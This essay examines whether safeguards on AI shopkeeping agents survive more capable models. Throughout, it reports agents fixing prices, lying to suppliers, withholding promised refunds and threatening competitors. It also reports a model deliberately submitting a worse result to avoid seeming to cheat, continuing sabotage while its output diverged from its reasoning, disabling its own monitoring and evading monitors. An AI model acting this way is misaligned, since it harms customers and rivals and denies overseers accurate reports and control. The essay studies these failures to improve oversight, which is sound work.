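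A capable agent might also spend money it doesn't have by buying on credit. Wholesalers often let reliable customers pay a month later, and an agent that orders sensibly and answers promptly would look reliable. The bank can't block these purchases, because it doesn't see them until payment is due. The operator would have to agree on a credit limit with each supplier.

An agent without a payment tool can't buy a MacBook, however capable it is, unless it gets card details or persuades someone to pay. The approver could easily spot a bad order in 2025, because reselling a laptop for $5 made no sense. A more capable agent should propose fewer bad orders, but those that remain should be harder to spot. Suppose a weak agent proposes 100 bad orders and the approver catches 95, so five get through. A stronger agent proposes only 20, but half of them look sensible and the approver catches only the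 other ten, so twice as many get through.

A model may also consider what a reviewer will find suspicious. Anthropic's system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a research task in which the model found the answers it was supposed to predict. It reasoned that a near-perfect score might look like cheating to a human reviewer, and submitted a less accurate result. Anthropic's staff found this among 20 transcripts that another model had flagged from a sample of 1,000, so it was rare. The staff could also read the model's reasoning, which someone approving a shop's orders might never see.

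Andon Labs' email reviewers could hold back any message in 2025, whereas AI Village's agents can send email themselves but are instructed to ask first. In both cases, the reviewer sees the email but may not see the plan behind it. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a simulated business in which Claude Fable 5 declined to join a cartel. "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices," it wrote, while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A reviewer would reasonably have approved this email, since matching a rival's prices without an agreement is generally legal in the United States, but would have learned nothing from it about what the agent planned to charge.

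The written procedures in Project Vend worked because Claudius followed them. A more capable agent should remember its procedures better than Luna remembered its staff handbook, but it may also be better at finding reasons why a rule doesn't apply. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model ruling out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, the model considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization", with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs found that Fable 5 rationalised its misbehaviour more than any other model it had tested. An agent could not use this kind of reasoning to get around a minimum price set in the checkout software.

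Seymour Cash, the manager agent, barely restrained the shopkeeper, Claudius, so a stronger shopkeeper would have had little to overcome. A stronger manager would probably be harder to persuade, and it may show less favouritism towards other Claude models. Anthropic asked several Claude models to grade transcripts, sometimes telling them that Claude had written the transcript and sometimes that another company's model had. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when told the author was Claude. For Opus 4.6 the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and for a version of Mythos Preview it was indistinguishable from zero.

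However, an impartial manager can still have the wrong goal. Anthropic and Andon Labs set Seymour up to pursue profit. A manager with no other goal has no reason to object when the shopkeeper avoids paying refunds, and the better it understands the business, the better it will recognize how much the shop saves.

Monitoring has relied on agents writing down what they intend to do. Outside testers working with Anthropic placed Mythos Preview in the middle of tasks where an AI had already started to undermine safety research. An early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its output did not match its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. The testers had started the sabotage themselves, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. But they suggest that a monitor with access only to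 an agent's messages would miss much more sabotage by the newer model, while one that can also read its reasoning would still have a good chance of catching it.

Donors to Doctors Without Borders paid through a page that sent their money to the charity, so a more persuasive agent would have raised more for the charity. The safeguard would fail if an agent linked to a different page to collect the money for another purpose. None of AI Village's agents is known to have tried this. A payment company's identity checks would make it harder, although one agent in MMM-Bench was willing to enter made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. The charity could also search for unauthorised pages that use its name.

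Andon Labs owes its shop staff their wages under their contracts, however capable Luna becomes. But a more capable agent could write a more convincing case for dismissing someone, and the people reviewing it would have to check the evidence more carefully. The contracts also don't cover people who aren't employees, such as the man whom Bengt, the office agent, hired to put together a gym. An agent trying to cut costs might hire more people that way.

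### Which failures would greater ability fix?

Agents have already become better at ordinary shopkeeping. In June 2026, Petersson said of the vending machines, "I don't actually think humans can do much better," according to Lichtenberg. That spring, he had told Latent Space that models were still far worse than a decent human in the Vending-Bench simulation. Both remarks may be fair, because the simulation includes adversarial suppliers and the human score is only Andon Labs' estimate, but they still leave a lot of doubt about how good the agents are.

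Newer models also seem to invent tools less often. Anthropic gave its models 500 requests that required a tool they didn't have, such as one for running code or reading a file. Earlier models often wrote out a fake result as if the tool had worked. Mythos Preview did this least often, and in the transcripts that Anthropic inspected, it consistently said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. The agent in Andon Labs' vending business that made up a script for filling Amazon carts would not have done so if it had responded this way.

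The test was much easier than running a shop because each request stood alone and no customer kept pressing for an answer. Persistent questioning can still sway the newer model, Mythos Preview. In some of its worst results on another Anthropic test, it accepted claims about itself that it should have resisted. The Wall Street Journal's reporters relied on the same kind of persistence. Vendo rejected a forged letter at Fortune, which is encouraging, but that test was shorter.

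Forgetting may be harder to fix, because a model that reasons more also fills its memory faster. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model used about five times as much text for its reasoning on the "Max" setting as on "High", had to compress its history more than twice as often, and performed much worse. An operator who pays for more reasoning could get an agent that remembers less of what it promised.

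Greater knowledge doesn't always help either. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that models would identify an act as illegal if asked directly, but could fail to notice when a customer tricked them into doing it. Claudius and Seymour might have recalled the US ban on onion futures if anyone had asked. Requiring an agent to ask "Is this legal?" before it agrees to an unusual contract could help, provided the agent recognises the contract as unusual.

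Since some safeguards depend on agents being weak, an operator could deliberately choose a weak agent. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, suggested training a small model to run a vending machine well and do little else. Such a model would be cheaper and have fewer ways to cause harm. Backlund found the idea interesting but doubted that it would work in a real shop, where an agent must handle all kinds of random events. He also warned that training a model only to maximise profit could go badly. Small models made almost no money in Vending-Bench at the time, so a narrow agent might be safe mainly because it couldn't run the business.

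### How stronger models behaved in Vending-Bench

Andon Labs tests new models in two simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending machine business for a year without competitors. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location, buy from the same suppliers, see each other's stock and exchange emails.

Andon Labs' founders began to worry with Claude Opus 4.6. Petersson told Latent Space that when they had Claude Code review the model's logs, it listed about ten lies, around a hundred price cartels and a case in which the model had exploited another agent's desperate situation. According to Futurism, one agreement raised the price of bottled water to $3, and the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

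Opus 4.6 promised a refund of only $3.50 and never paid it. The model first reasoned that paying would cost less than dealing with more emails, but then decided to save the money and accept the risk of a bad review.

Andon Labs next tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as substantially more aggressive than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate delivery that the supplier had not billed it for. Andon Labs did not get to test the final version. Anthropic expects that version to behave at least modestly better because it was more considerate of others in Anthropic's own tests, but few of those tests combined several agents with a long task.

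Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models. It still fixed prices, but less often, and Andon Labs saw none of the earlier lies about refunds or threats over supplies. Fable 5 then returned to some of the earlier tactics. It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock.

Andon Labs ran Fable 5 in the Arena five times against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices; Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In other simulated businesses, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to form cartels.

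Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose a cartel. This only partly explains the difference, because the share of its messages about coordinating prices was also more than twice as large as Opus 4.8's.

TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids and broke agreements with its rivals while setting its record average balance. One of those rivals, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

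Opus 4.6 revealed its lies mostly in its reasoning, so a model that kept its reasoning hidden could look more honest than it was. This complicates Petersson's claim to Latent Space in the spring that recent models from OpenAI and Google almost never behaved this way. He acknowledged that they might just be better at hiding it.

Misconduct and profit did not always go together. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and also earned less than Opus 4.7. Fable 5 finished behind both of its opponents in the Arena. A developer's training choices therefore seem to matter as well as a model's ability. An operator who switches to a new model can lose a safeguard that depended on the old model's honesty, even if the new one is no better at running a shop. This is a practical problem because Project Vend changed models at least twice while its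 shops were open.

### Did the prompts cause the misconduct?

The Arena prompt gave the models a strong reason to be ruthless. It told them to earn more than their competitors and warned that all but the most profitable would be shut down at the end of the simulated year. In the version without competitors, the prompt told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

Andon Labs tried different prompt wordings on some of its models. When the prompt said that the score depended only on ethical behaviour and not on money, the misconduct stopped. With prompts between that and a demand for profit at any cost, the models misbehaved some of the time, and less often as the wording became milder. This suggests that operators can prevent a lot of misconduct by not demanding profit at any cost. Seymour's early prompts, which told it to put profit first, now look riskier than they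 did when Claudius was giving away tungsten cubes.

But some businesses will write aggressive prompts, and Petersson doubts that a model should do something harmful just because its prompt is aggressive. A human manager whose boss says "do whatever it takes" is still expected to pay refunds, and an honest agent would pay them too.

A more basic objection is that nobody got hurt. Petersson compares the problem to killing a character in the video game Grand Theft Auto, which doesn't worry us because the player knows it is a game. A model that recognises a simulation might likewise lie to an imaginary customer and treat real ones well. Fable 5 provided some evidence for the first part of this when it reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

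Petersson isn't confident that models can always tell a simulation from a real deployment. Backlund points out that developers train models in many simulations described as real. A model may therefore learn to doubt such descriptions, and still doubt them when it runs a real shop. An agent that cheats only when it thinks its customers are imaginary could then cheat real people.

Fable 5 doesn't fit the video game comparison perfectly, because it refused some things even in the simulation. It lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one evaluation, but suggests that the model's limits might depend on how easily someone could detect the act rather than on how much harm it would do. If so, an agent would behave worst where its operator's monitoring is weakest. A more innocent explanation is that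 developers may have trained the model to refuse insurance fraud, which is plainly a crime, whereas a conversation about prices can drift into collusion.

### Evidence from outside commerce

The shops' agents rarely tried to break a technical limit, but agents elsewhere did in 2026. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security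 Institute, December 2026) reports that recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. The institute also found that, when told to break out of weak simulated test environments, these models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. In the research task that Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview used unexpected administrator access to find the answers.

None of these agents was running a shop, and some could run commands on a computer, which Claudius could not. But the cases weaken the assumption that a model can't change limits set outside it. A filter on outgoing email depends on the operator's software, unlike a landlord's lease or a bank's refusal, so an agent that can run code on the same system might be able to change the filter, by accident or on purpose. Claudius's limits were strong because it had few tools. Similar limits on Bengt, which can run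 code, would need much better protection.

If later models write down less of their reasoning, operators will have to rely more on records from outside the agent, such as bank statements and suppliers' invoices, to monitor agents. A monitor can find an unpaid refund by comparing the shop's promises with its payments, even if the agent never wrote that it meant to keep the money.

### Is safety from human approval a mirage?

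Andon Labs writes in its Y Combinator profile that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." But in its 2025 safety report, the company credited a person at the final purchasing step with stopping the MacBook order, and said it would keep people involved in high-stakes actions until it was certain that its agents and controls were robust enough. The two statements are compatible if the profile is about the future and the report is about the present, but the profile doesn't make that distinction.

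Andon Labs' first argument is that agents will act too fast for people to review every decision. An agent that makes a decision every ten seconds makes 2,880 in an eight-hour day. A person who takes two minutes to check each one can check 240, so one agent would need twelve reviewers. Backlund expects agents a thousand times faster than people, which would make full review impossible. A company that insisted on full review would lose customers to one that didn't. Petersson told Fortune that the danger to established companies would come from new ones that "basically have no humans in them at all".

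If companies kept a reviewer but sped up the checks, the reviewer would have time only to click "approve". That might be worse than having no reviewer, because customers, managers and regulators would believe that someone was checking. A more capable agent would also make fewer obvious mistakes for the reviewer to notice and give more persuasive reasons to agree. On this view, operators should develop, while the stakes are still low, controls that work without people. Andon Labs has tried to do this in experiments where a trusted model edits or blocks another agent's replies.

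Human approval is easiest to justify for a small number of important decisions. An automatic check could have caught the MacBook trick only if someone had thought of a suitable rule in advance, such as a minimum resale price. People can ask questions nobody wrote into the software, such as whether a vending machine company has any use for MIT's algorithms.

The argument about speed is also weaker for a shop than for a purely digital business. An agent may choose a brand of crisps in a millisecond, but the crisps take two days to arrive, so waiting an hour for approval of a large order would matter very little. The same is true of signing a three-year lease, or hiring or dismissing an employee. Advertising and rented servers are different, because an agent can spend thousands of dollars on them before anyone reads a message. An automatic limit is better than a reviewer for these purchases.

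Companies' incentives could also change. A government could require a person to approve dismissals, for instance, so that no employer gained an advantage by leaving them to an agent. Notes accompanying the interview on The Cognitive Revolution suggest that insurers might charge much more to cover general-purpose models that are open to misuse than narrow ones. Insurers could similarly offer a discount to companies that keep a person in charge of large payments, if claims data showed that this helped.

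The main disagreement is about whether important decisions will remain rare and easy to recognise. If an agent makes ten decisions a month that could seriously harm someone, a person can examine each one properly. But serious harm can also build up from small actions that each look harmless, such as hundreds of emails or a long series of price changes. A person approving actions individually would miss this, and would have to review the overall pattern instead.

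Andon Labs is probably right that people can't approve everything a fast agent does, but approval can still provide some safety. Andon Labs' own reviewers stopped real mistakes by checking a few kinds of action. The word "mirage" fits best when the reviewer sees only the agent's summary and has no time to look further, and much less well when the reviewer can check the price on the retailer's page, call the customer and refuse the action.

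People also did more than approve the agents' actions in phase two of Project Vend. Anthropic says the agents needed a great deal of human support, some of it to get them out of trouble with customers. An operator that removes its approvers may still need staff to cancel contracts or apologise to customers. Those staff would step in after a mistake, when it is usually more expensive to fix.

### How far does this evidence reach?

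All of these businesses handled small sums. An agent with $1,000 has little to gain from an elaborate fraud, and its operator can write off the loss. The customers who attacked the agents were mostly office workers having fun. Their many attempts are useful, but they had no reason to spend months planning a theft or to hide a successful trick from their colleagues. Professional criminals would do both, and might take a little each week rather than announce that everything was free.

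The operators were also unusually friendly to the agents. They were willing to lose money for an interesting result, and they stepped in to help when things went wrong. An ordinary owner would probably give an agent less freedom but might watch it less closely. Andon Labs' experiments therefore can't show how often agents would cause trouble in a typical shop.

Much of the evidence about stronger models comes from Andon Labs, which works with the companies that develop them. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that xAI probably wouldn't have invited Andon Labs on stage at the Grok 4 launch if the model had come fourth in Vending-Bench. He didn't know how this affected the company subconsciously, and thought it might be concerning. When Latent Space asked about Mythos Preview, the founders could repeat only what Anthropic had already published. However, they have reported a lot of bad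 behaviour by Anthropic's models even though Anthropic was one of their earliest customers, which makes their reports more credible.

Agents may also suspect that they are in a test. In one outside evaluation that Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview had to tell records of real use from imitations made for testing. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6 and 66% for Sonnet 4.6. In 12% of another set of evaluations, it said without being asked that it might be in a test. Anthropic warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the share of tests it recognised could be higher.

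A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the results in either direction. The model may behave better than usual, which would make a safeguard look stronger than it is. It may also behave worse than it would with real customers if it thinks they are imaginary, as Fable 5 perhaps did. Using a real shop helps, but the agents there also had good reasons to be suspicious, because customers asked for tungsten cubes and a Cybertruck. Andon Labs said in 2025 that it might move its machines to places where fewer people try to trick the models if they became aware of their unusual situation.
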